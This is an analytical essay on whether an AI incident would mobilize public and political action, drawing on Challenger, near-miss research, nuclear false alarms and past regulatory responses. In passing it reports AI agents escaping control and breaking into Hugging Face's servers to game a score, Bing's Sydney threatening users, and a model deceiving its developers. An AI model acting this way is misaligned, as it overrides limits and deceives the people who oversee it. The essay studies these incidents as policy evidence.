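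Downs thought this would happen to an issue if most people don't suffer much from it, if its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and if it stops being exciting. The first two conditions fit AI well, because few people have come to serious harm from it and more than a billion use it. The last fits less well, because new models and incidents keep putting AI back in the news. Downs also expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than concern about most issues, partly because the public could blame a small group of rich and powerful villains. The public could blame the leaders of AI companies in the same way, since 74% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in them.

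Downs's account supports the hopeful side more than it first appears to. Attention doesn't have to last if somebody uses it to set up a lasting institution. Opinions can also outlast attention, as they seem to have done after 2023 in Pew's figures. The more serious difficulty is whether support would survive the drawbacks of regulation. In September, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. But they hadn't yet lost jobs, had to use worse products or seen China take the lead because of such standards, and some of that support would probably disappear if they did.

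The best evidence on how events affect concern about a larger risk comes from research on climate change. Floods and fires hit only some places, so researchers can compare people who lived through them with people who didn't. "Extreme Weather Events and Climate Change Concern" (Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor, 2016) found that Americans who had experienced more extreme weather were modestly more concerned about climate change, but only when the weather was recent. "How Will Climate Change Shape Climate Opinion?" (Howe and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect.

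Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) looked at votes in California, which are stronger evidence than survey answers. Support for costly climate measures on the ballot was 5 to 6 percentage points higher among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire, but the effect almost vanished beyond 15 kilometres. It was concentrated in areas that voted Democratic and close to zero in strongly Republican areas, so the fires changed votes only where people were already inclined to connect them with climate change.

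These results give reason to doubt that a news story about AI would have an effect that a nearby fire did not. However, floods and fires are familiar hazards, and people can always attribute the latest one to bad luck. There is no such history of AI systems escaping their operators, so the first clear case would provide more information than another hot summer. That should make it more persuasive, at least to people who understand it.

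### Which warnings people find compelling

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI might get people to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. This forces people to make trade-offs, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important.

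Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which worked about equally well however the researchers phrased them. Weapons came in the middle. Existential risk did worst overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Mental health scored low largely because of one message, about someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. The other two messages on that theme scored about average.

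The researchers offer three psychological reasons why existential risk fails to mobilize people. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay less attention to dangers unrelated to their own experience. The third reason seems the strongest. The first relies on terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people cling to what they already believe. A large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce one of that theory's classic results.

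A more basic limitation is that the test only ranks messages against each other, so even the winner could be too weak to make people act. The researchers' own focus groups suggest this is possible. People cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test may therefore have measured which worry feels most real to people, rather than which would make them protest.

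The test also took place nine months before the break-in, so it shows how persuasive existential risk is as an argument without an incident to support it. Trippenbach and colleagues stress that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. By that reasoning, a vivid case of AI escaping control should make the argument more persuasive, and it would be worth repeating the test to see whether the July break-in had that effect.

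The suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, had already drawn public attention to AI regulation. According to the researchers, Americans had almost never searched online for "AI regulation", even after prominent scientists warned of extinction in 2023, but searches rose when the press covered his death in late August 2025. Parents could imagine it happening to their own children. The researchers hope that pressure over jobs and children will draw more attention to AI as a whole and so lead to rules for the larger risks. That could happen, but legislators could also respond with age checks and retraining schemes, which would do nothing to keep a powerful model under control.

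### Why some events set off a movement

Some events have mobilized large numbers of people without hurting anyone. Activists in Europe had been organizing against genetic engineering since the 1980s, with limited success. In 1997 and 1998, a run of news about genetically modified food turned their cause into a mass movement. In August 1998, for instance, a scientist claimed on British television that modified potatoes had harmed rats. Britain's national academy of science later judged the work flawed, but by then supermarkets were dropping modified ingredients. The European Union approved no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004.

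Protest researchers call incidents that move people to act "trigger events". One researcher, who studied the campaign against genetically modified food for lessons about AI, concluded that the campaign could exploit the events of 1997 and 1998 partly because people had spent more than a decade building it. The timing also helped, because many Europeans had just lost trust in food regulators over mad cow disease. Shoppers could act on their fears by buying a different product. It is harder to imagine millions of people boycotting AI when their employers expect them to use it.

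The American civil rights movement shows the importance of organization even more clearly. In March 1955 police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested 15-year-old Claudette Colvin for refusing to give up a bus seat to a white passenger, and no boycott followed. When they arrested Rosa Parks for the same thing nine months later, a local women's group that had already been planning a boycott printed tens of thousands of leaflets overnight. Local leaders also thought Parks, a respected activist, would make a better symbol. An injustice provoked people in this case and many others, which suggests that an AI incident with an innocent victim and a guilty company could mobilize more people than a technically more frightening one.

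Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks an event works as a warning only for people who have already learned what it would mean. They have to know beforehand what evidence would show that AI is dangerous, recognize that evidence quickly when the event provides it, and see from the event something they can do next. Otherwise, Elmore expects them to be shocked for a while and then forget about it. On this view, campaigners who wait for a disaster to persuade people, instead of preparing them in advance, will waste the opportunity.

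Elmore's main example is a personal one. Elmore had studied what linguists said about whether machines could master human language, and saw at once on trying ChatGPT that AI was much closer to human ability than expected. Within months, Elmore had left a job in another field to start PauseAI US. As a second example, Elmore recalls that AI safety experts had agreed that seeing a model deceive its developers would be a reason to shut everything down. When an experiment at Anthropic showed something like it, they argued about whether it counted, and the chance to act passed.

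Elmore's own example also limits the claim. ChatGPT raised concern about AI by 14 points in Pew's survey, and very few of the people who became more concerned had been reading about linguistics or AI risk. So an event can change what unprepared people think, but it doesn't make many of them quit their jobs. Elmore's claim is much more convincing about action than about opinion. The California wildfires support the part about action, because they changed votes only where people already had a suitable explanation.

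When Elmore published the argument, some readers thought it attacked a weak version of the hope that an incident would mobilize the public, since campaigners can expect shocks without relying on them. One reader suggested that campaigners who expect shocks should prepare differently from those who expect slow persuasion. They should have proposals ready, get to know officials before asking them for anything, and avoid losing credibility by making claims that will only sound reasonable after an incident. Elmore agreed, but replied that these preparations only work if a group of people does the slow work of persuasion in the meantime. Another reader added that an event can be so shocking that people refuse to believe it.

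After the July break-in, the public arguably had most of what Elmore asks for, except an obvious next step for an ordinary person. People could see without training in AI safety why a machine that breaks out and attacks a company is dangerous, and large majorities already wanted AI to have an off switch. The kill switch bill was the nearest thing to a next step, but somebody would have had to tell voters that it existed and ask them to call their representative.

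### Signs of action in 2026

The clearest case of the public slowing AI down in 2026 began before the break-in and had little to do with losing control of AI. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), published in May, reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first three months of the year amid local opposition. Morgan Stanley analysts described public resistance as an emerging limit on the industry's growth. In YouGov's poll a few weeks later, 60% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 24% supported one.

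Opponents of data centres worry about electricity bills, noise, the environment and jobs. They have advantages that campaigners against existential risk lack. A proposed data centre has a specific location, usually needs a council vote by a certain date, and has neighbours who already know each other. A few hundred people at a meeting can block it, though this may achieve less than it seems to, because the company can often build somewhere else. The AI Policy Institute found that when voters had to choose, 47% preferred a local data centre with guardrails and 38% preferred a ban. Even so, these residents have interfered with the supply of computing power more directly than anyone who was angry about Hugging Face.

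There is no good evidence yet of a comparable public response to the break-in. The midterm elections of November 3 are a poor measure of one, because votes also reflected people's views about prices, the war in Iran and everything else. Protest turnout and donations to campaign groups would be more informative, because people protest or donate for one cause at a time. The employees' letter a week after OpenAI's admission shows that some people in the industry were willing to act, but not that the public was, and the employees may have been planning it anyway. Repeating The Argument's question about top issues would also help, because it would show whether AI had become a higher priority for people even if their opinions of it had hardly changed.

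A movement wouldn't need the support of most of the country. If about 2% of registered voters both expect extinction and rank AI among their top issues, that is around three million people. They already held these views before the break-in, and a small fraction of them could fill the streets of Washington if somebody organized them.

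## How repeated incidents and near-misses come to seem normal

An incident that alarms people the first time may not alarm them the fifth time. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's servers and does little damage, and the agent's developer then fixes the flaw. One observer could conclude that agents are dangerous and everybody was lucky, while another could conclude that the safeguards work, since nothing terrible happened. Both conclusions fit the facts, and people who earn money from AI or like using it have a reason to prefer the reassuring one.

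Feeling reassured by harmless near-misses is sometimes reasonable. The risk of disaster depends on how often near-misses happen and what share of them become disasters. Suppose someone expects one near-miss a year and guesses that one in ten will end in disaster, for an estimated risk of 0.1 disasters a year. If they give that guess about as much weight as ten observations, ten harmless near-misses over ten years should lower it to one in twenty, halving the estimated risk. But if all ten happen in a single year, near-misses are apparently about ten times as common as expected. The estimated risk is then 10 × 5%, or 0.5 disasters a year, five times the original figure. Someone who considers only the harmless outcomes will feel safer in this case too, when they should be more worried.

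The calculation also assumes that the share of near-misses that end badly stays the same. For AI it probably doesn't, because each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't, and the harmless incidents on record mostly involved weaker systems.

### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings should have held it in. NASA had known for years that the gas sometimes eroded these seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why the agency kept flying and called the process the "normalization of deviance". A 1996 book on the subject popularized the term, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

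Vaughan found that NASA repeated a cycle in which engineers saw a sign of danger, the agency formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, the agency formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted. The limit therefore moved from cautious in 1977 to very risky in 1986, although nobody ever decided to make so large a change. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that a backup O-ring held the gas in each time, and that NASA waived its own requirements for the seals when it could have stopped to redesign the joint.

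Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the evidence of shuttle damage was confusing at the time. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage was worse than they had come to accept, but the circumstances were so unusual that they didn't expect it to happen again. Eventually erosion became so common that engineers took it as a sign the shuttle was working as predicted. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers warned about the cold weather but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers. The shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster, but those flights were poor evidence about a launch in such low temperatures.

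Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring erosion, but senior officials relied on the project engineers for technical information, so the formal reviews mostly passed on the engineers' view that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, and its outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. NASA always stopped flying to fix an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it wouldn't delay flights to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. So people with a stake in continuing can sincerely choose the reassuring interpretation without hiding anything, which makes the problem harder to solve than a cover-up would be.

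Although millions of people had watched the Challenger disaster, NASA went on to normalize another problem. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven astronauts because a piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had been coming off for years. A few days after the accident, the programme's manager held up a similar piece and doubted that it could be the cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." NASA had set up a safety office after Challenger but never gave it direct authority over safety staff at its centres, who were funded by the activities they oversaw. Later budget decisions by the White House and Congress undermined other reforms.

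The assessors who began working inside AI companies in the autumn of 2026 are in a better position than NASA's outside panel, because they are there all the time. But they also depend on the company for much of what they know, and they can't stop a training run.

### Experiments on near-misses

It is hard to tell from one agency's history whether people in general misread near-misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, the management researchers Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. To save time, the manager had skipped a review and failed to investigate a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went well, some that the flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position, and the rest that the flaw ruined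 the mission. The manager's decisions were the same in all three versions. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near-miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

In a related experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover on through a possible dust storm or wait. Everyone knew the odds that a severe storm would damage it. About three-quarters of those who also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive, compared with about one in eight of those who did not. Since both groups had the same odds, a revised estimate of the probability doesn't easily explain the difference. In *Close encounters*, Dillon suggests that near-misses change how dangerous an event feels without much changing how likely people think it is.

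The effect of a near-miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about evacuating before a hurricane, going on a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw the near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. People who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions than the first group. For example, someone whose house came through a storm untouched may conclude that it is safe, but if a falling tree crushed a neighbour's car, they are more likely to think about what the tree could have done to them. Dillon calls the reassuring kind a resilient near-miss and the frightening kind a vulnerable one. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*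 (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) describes the underlying error as mistaking good luck for resilience.

*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports another hurricane experiment, in which people who learned of a harmless near-miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who learned of none. The two groups had the same appetite for risk, but those who learned of the near-miss felt more optimistic. Near-misses that show how easily disaster could have struck avoid this effect, but in these studies they mostly seem to have restored the caution people would have had anyway. If the same is true of AI, a frightening near-miss may only cancel the effect of the reassuring ones, leaving the public no more cautious than if there had been none.

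These participants were mostly imagining the danger, though, and real storms provide some contrary evidence. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that summer. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect and found that the needless evacuation had only a minor influence on people's decisions about Fran. The experiments also tested how people protect themselves, and someone who wouldn't board up their own windows might still vote for stricter building rules.

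The July break-in can be seen as a sign of resilience, because the harm was limited, or of luck, because the agents had enough access to do much more damage. Companies usually announce their repairs along with the incident, which encourages people to think of the incident as a disaster that did not occur.

### How quickly the unusual becomes ordinary

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how long people keep noticing unusual weather. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county and week were about the weather. They compared these counts with local temperature records going back to 1981, allowing for rain, humidity and cloud.

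People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But once a county had been unusually cold at the same time of year for more than five years in a row, the cold no longer prompted extra tweets from its residents. Interest in unusual heat seemed to fade even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People generally judged the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

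Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather, to check whether people had stopped commenting on extreme temperatures because they had adapted, with warmer coats or better air conditioning. Extreme temperatures still worsened people's mood after five to ten years of exposure, long after they had stopped being surprised enough to comment. Under a scenario with very high emissions, someone whose sense of normal shifted this quickly would find about a quarter of the years in this century cooler than expected, even as the country warmed greatly.

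The study separates how people feel about something from how much they talk about it, and the same split could appear with AI. People might dislike break-ins by AI agents as much as ever while journalists stop writing about them. But nobody has shown that people get used to AI incidents at the same speed. They might do so within months because there is so much AI news, but a new kind of incident could still stand out in a way that another cold March doesn't.

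### False alarms of nuclear war

A near-miss that people never hear about can neither alarm them nor come to seem normal to them. On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a training exercise appeared as a real one on American warning screens, and fighter planes took off before officers established that there were no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings, and bomber crews started their engines. On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more than five.

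Newspapers reported the American alarms, and two senators investigated them and published a report in October 1980, but the alarms never became a major public issue. The Soviet Union kept the 1983 alarm secret, and most of the world did not hear of it until the 1990s. The secrecy mattered because the public would have been receptive to the news. A month after Petrov's decision, an organized movement brought out more than a million people in Western Europe to march against new American nuclear missiles, but the marchers did not know about the alarm, which was the best evidence for their fears.

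Knowledge of near-misses can fail to spread even when nobody keeps it secret. LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) points out that such knowledge is often local and specific, whereas the policy-making that follows a disaster is very public. Undertakers, for example, may notice an unusual pattern of deaths before any government department does. Similarly, an engineer reading logs at an AI company may be the first to notice a problem but be unable to tell whether other companies have seen it too.

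People still disagree about what the nuclear alarms show, now that they are public. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern describes a common reply to anyone who lists them: no city has suffered a nuclear attack since the Second World War, so the Cold War was never going to end in one. Safety researchers have a more careful version of this dispute. Some think the record of nuclear weapons accidents shows how lucky the world was, while others think it shows how well the many layers of protection worked, and there is no agreed way to decide between them. Several decades without a nuclear war rule out a very high yearly risk, but not a risk of 1% a year, which most people would find intolerable if they thought about it.

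### The chatbot that became a joke

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users, and told a *New York Times* journalist to end his marriage. Gwern uses Sydney to explain why people may not recognize a warning about AI. A system that tries something sinister but does no harm is probably too weak to do any, so it will look clumsy or even cute, like a small child who coldly threatens to kill an adult. Adults laugh because they know nearly all such children grow up to be decent people. Parents of a child with a severe developmental disorder might find the same story chilling, and nobody knows how AI systems will develop.

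Microsoft treated Sydney's behaviour as a bug and patched it, while people online made songs and memes about it. The character later reappeared in other companies' models, which had apparently learned about it from articles and posts. Gwern reports striking examples from a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, but by then a model that could imitate Sydney was no longer newsworthy. Anyone who had said they would worry after a real warning could say that Sydney wasn't one. Gwern expects the standard for a "real" warning to keep rising in this way.

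People were right that Sydney was harmless, since it couldn't carry out its threats, but it would be a mistake to assume the same of its successors. Early failures also don't always look funny. Few people laughed when agents broke into Hugging Face, although the agents did it for an absurd reason, to get a good score from a program that wasn't checking. It is harder to dismiss the concern that the standard for what alarms people keeps rising. A chatbot that threatened its users would probably get much less coverage today than Sydney did, and by 2029 a break-in that does little damage could seem just as ordinary.

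### Armed robots without a moment of shock

Decades of films have prepared people to be horrified by machines that hunt humans, but these machines came into use without any single event that shocked the world. Drones dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024, causing regional outrage but no lasting response. By 2024, small drones were hunting people in Ukraine. Russian soldiers later surrendered to machines during Ukrainian assaults that used only robots, and in April 2026 Ukraine captured a position with unmanned vehicles alone. Its defence ministry reported nearly 24,500 ground-robot missions in the first three months of that year. China exports armed four-legged robots. Most of this appeared as defence industry news.

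Each step was small and, for most people, far away. Ukraine's General Staff credits the robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30%, and people who see machines destroyed in place of soldiers are likely to want more of them for their own army. Military software has spread even less visibly. The US armed forces began developing a system called Maven in 2017 to help find targets, and an estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. Some operators distrusted such tools at first but reportedly became less sceptical as they used them.

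This normalization differs from NASA's because the robots mostly did what their operators wanted, whereas the O-rings were failing and engineers found reasons to accept it. Opponents therefore have no accident to investigate or broken rule to enforce. If police in a rich democracy used armed robots against protesters, the footage could still cause an uproar because the victims would be fellow citizens on a familiar street. But the police could truthfully reply that the technology had been in use for years.

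### Why near-misses in aviation lead to changes

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US aviation regulator responded by setting up a confidential system for reporting near-misses. NASA has run it since 1976, so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Analysts remove the names and send out warnings about hazards. NASA was running this system, one of the most respected for learning from other people's near-misses, while it was getting used to eroded O-rings on its own space shuttle.

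Near-misses are useful to investigators because the people involved survive and can describe what happened. Aviation experts also know from past crashes what a near-miss can turn into and roughly how often, so a close call reminds them of a danger they already believe in. The passengers may know only that the plane landed safely. With loss of control over AI, almost everyone is in the passengers' position, because there has been no full-scale accident to compare the near-misses with. People are still trying to work out how dangerous the technology is, and every harmless incident can look like evidence that it isn't dangerous.

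Collecting all the reports also helps with a problem of hindsight. Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near-misses. That is probably true, but investigators search for warning signs after a disaster and rarely look where nothing went wrong. To know whether a sign is a useful warning, they need to know how often it appeared without an accident. They can't learn that from a public list of AI incidents that includes only the alarming ones.

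Aviation's success in learning from incidents offers limited support for the hope that an AI warning shot would mobilize the public, because the public has little to do with it. Pilots report incidents, analysts sort the reports, and airlines and regulators make changes that most passengers never hear about. These changes make flying safer without reducing how much people fly. A similar system for AI might greatly improve how well agents are contained during testing, and its success could make people more comfortable with building stronger agents.

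Repeated incidents can also change the public's mind, if people see them as a pattern. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, other 737 MAXs kept flying, and much of the early suspicion fell on the airline and the pilots. Less than five months later, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Within days, regulators around the world had grounded the fleet. The second crash killed fewer people, but it resembled the first so closely that an explanation specific to one airline or its pilots was no longer believable. The break-ins by several developers' models in 2026 also resembled one another, although they were far less harmful than the crashes, and a few more with the same cause might persuade people who dismissed the earlier ones.

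Whether people see repeated incidents as a growing warning or stop noticing them depends a lot on what they compare each one with. Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and any breach counts as a failure, even if a thousand earlier ones ended harmlessly. NASA's engineers instead compared each damaged O-ring with the last one they had accepted. The danger thresholds in AI companies' safety rules could serve as a fixed standard, as minimum distances do in air traffic control. But the companies set these thresholds themselves and can change them when a new model comes close. Before any of the summer's break-ins, Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause.

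## What past disasters led to and how long it took

Regulators could ground the 737 MAX within days because they already had the legal power. If a disaster reveals a danger that existing rules don't cover, governments first have to pass a law or agree on a treaty, which usually takes much longer. The table compares seven disasters and one near-miss, the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union almost went to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba.

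The count of months runs from the event to the date governments signed or adopted the rule. For thalidomide, a sedative that damaged unborn children, it starts at the first public warning, and for Covid-19 at the first report to the World Health Organization (WHO).

| Event | Harm | Response | Months | Effect on the technology or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide (November 1961) | Over 10,000 children with birth defects worldwide, 17 known cases in the US | US drug law, October 1962 | 11 | Safer drugs, and far fewer new ones |
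| Cuban missile crisis (October 1962) | Near-miss, with one American pilot shot down and killed | Hotline, June 1963, and partial nuclear test ban, August 1963 | 8 and 10 | Tests moved underground, and arsenals kept growing |
| Seveso, Italy: dioxin leak from a chemical plant (July 1976) | No immediate deaths, about 200 cases of a severe skin disease | European directive on major accidents, June 1982 | 71 | Safer plants |
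| Three Mile Island, US: partial reactor meltdown (March 1979) | No detectable health effects | US rule on emergency planning, August 1980 | 17 | Safer and more expensive reactors |
| Bhopal, India: gas leak from a pesticide plant (December 1984) | Thousands of deaths | US law on chemical hazards, October 1986 | 22 | Public information and emergency plans |
| Chernobyl, USSR: reactor explosion (April 1986) | About 30 early deaths, perhaps 9,000 later ones from cancer | Treaty on early notification, September 1986 | 5 | Faster warnings to other countries |
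| Fukushima, Japan: meltdowns after a tsunami (March 2011) | Perhaps 130 later cancer deaths, and more deaths from the evacuation | German law to close all reactors, July 2011 | 5 | Germany gave up nuclear power |
| Covid-19 (December 2019) | 7 million official deaths, 28 million excess deaths | Amended health regulations, June 2024, and a Pandemic Agreement that is not yet in force | 53, and over 83 so far | Little prevention |

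The estimates of cancer deaths come from AI Impacts, which notes that the Chernobyl figure is disputed and that the Fukushima deaths are probably too few to detect. Even with that uncertainty, the speed of the response had little to do with the number of deaths. The slowest responses followed a leak that killed nobody at the time and a pandemic that killed millions.

Most of these rules made a technology safer but left it in use. Only Germany gave one up, closing its last three reactors in April 2023, twelve years after Fukushima. The test ban was a real but narrow restriction. Diplomats had been negotiating a ban since 1958, while the public worried about radioactive fallout, but the version they agreed on still allowed underground tests, which are harder for other countries to detect. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The hotline, a direct communication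 link between Washington and Moscow, made a future crisis safer but didn't reduce the number of weapons.

After Chernobyl, governments agreed on a treaty to warn one another of such accidents. The Soviet government had waited 36 hours before telling even the local residents, and other countries began to find out when monitors in Sweden picked up the radiation. Governments agreed quickly partly because the treaty required so little of them. No country had to close a reactor, and the UN's nuclear agency had published voluntary guidelines on such warnings the year before.

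### How thalidomide rescued a stalled bill

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, he thought that patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertisements misled them. The resulting bill found little support in Congress.

Meanwhile, a company had applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, the US drug regulator, refused to approve it because the evidence for its safety was poor. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz publicly linked the drug to severe birth defects. By March 1962 many countries had banned it, but most Americans had still heard little about it.

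Kefauver went to the press in July to revive a bill that was losing momentum, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Americans learned that the company had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets while it waited for approval, and that doctors had given them to about 20,000 patients in a loosely run trial. At least 207 of them were pregnant. Congress passed the bill unanimously in early October, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10, less than three months after Kefauver went to the press.

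The political scientist John Kingdon described this kind of opportunity in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He thought three things develop largely independently. Officials notice some problems and ignore others. Specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone wants them. The political situation changes with elections, the national mood and pressure from organized groups. A policy window opens when a problem or a political change gives an existing proposal a chance. Someone Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur then has to connect the three.

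On this account, a disaster rarely leads to a law by itself. It draws attention to a problem, but lawmakers can't write a good bill in a few weeks, so they use one that already exists. The chance to act also passes quickly, because people may feel that they have dealt with the problem, fail to get anything passed and give up, or turn to another crisis. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credits national shock with passing the drug law and says little about the role of Kefauver's three-year investigation. The shock probably was decisive, but without the investigation Congress would have had no bill to pass.

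The ready proposal doesn't have to fit the disaster very well. The old law already required drugs to be safe, and Kelsey had used it to keep thalidomide off the market. The main new requirement was that drugs also had to work, but thalidomide was an effective sedative. Kefauver also added provisions drafted by the FDA that did address the disaster, including tighter control of clinical trials. But according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, the bill had lost most of its provisions on prices, its original purpose, by the time it passed.

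Critics think the haste did damage. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law "crisis-driven regulatory panic" because it entrenched animal testing, even though thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. Congress had also been about to consider rules for medical devices, but it set them aside to deal with drugs and didn't pass them until 1976, as MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation* (2023) explains.

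Other countries responded much more slowly to the same disaster, though it had hurt them far more. Britain, with hundreds of affected children, set up a committee on drug safety and a system for doctors to report side effects, but its new medicines law only took effect in 1971, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, which studies another drug suspected of causing birth defects. West Germany, where the drug was first sold and where it harmed the most children, didn't pass a comparable law until 1976. The United States had only 17 known cases, but it already had a bill waiting and a senator who badly wanted to pass it.

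The drop in new drugs after the 1962 law is the most encouraging part of this history for people who want restraint. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it. Economists still argue about how much of that drop the law caused, since companies had already begun to introduce fewer new drugs before 1962. But the law, which Congress passed to improve safety, very likely slowed a whole industry, and most patients never noticed which drugs they were missing.

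### A meltdown in an industry already in decline

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The instruments wrongly showed that the valve was closed, so the operators cut the flow of emergency water, and part of the reactor core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average radiation dose to the roughly two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

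The reaction was much larger than the harm. The regulator stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year and then changed its rules on equipment, training and emergency plans. It put at least two resident inspectors at every plant, expanding a programme it had authorized in 1977. The industry set up its own institute to police safety. People who hope for a harmless AI warning shot can reasonably cite this case, because a frightening event with almost no victims permanently changed how a government supervised a technology.

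US companies had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, though people often blame the accident for that too. Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reports that orders fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) found that 40% of all the US reactors cancelled between 1960 and 2010 had been cancelled before the accident.

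The economics had turned against the nuclear industry years before the accident. Koomey and Hultman's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...* sets out the evidence. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only about 3% after the oil shocks. Electricity companies like to have 15–20% more capacity than peak demand requires. By 1975 they had 35% more, so they had little reason to build. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which is very bad for a project that takes a decade to earn any money. Some companies had also started building with as little as a tenth of the design finished.

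Koomey and Hultman distinguish between reactors already under construction and reactors not yet ordered. New rules raised costs and caused delays for the first group. It is much less clear that companies would have ordered more reactors without the accident, given all the other problems. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Koomey and Hultman conclude that the other causes together mattered more for new orders, but they accept that the accident did lasting damage to the industry's credibility, because the industry had promised that nothing like it could happen.

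*Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) instead emphasizes regulation, treating the accident as a natural experiment that suddenly and permanently made safety rules stricter. Both accounts can be right, since a regulator can become much stricter with an industry that was going to shrink anyway. Scripps News reports that US companies opened 44 nuclear plants and cancelled 67 in the decade after the accident. Looking only at the cancellations would greatly overestimate the accident's effect.

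The same caution applies to Chernobyl. About 20 new reactors a year started up worldwide in the 15 years before it, but five years afterwards the average was down to four, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. By 1979 an American reactor took about twelve years to build. If that was at all typical, then before Chernobyl exploded, companies had already decided against many of the reactors that would have started up in 1991.

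There is better evidence that Chernobyl changed politics. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares how the same members of the US Congress voted over time. Donations from fossil fuel companies were associated with votes against nuclear power only after the accident, when the donations also grew. In Britain, Labour MPs sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely than other Labour MPs to speak against nuclear power, but they didn't speak more about other dangers to the public. So the accident gave an opportunity to groups that already had the money and motive to oppose nuclear power, and their influence may help explain why construction slowed most in democracies.

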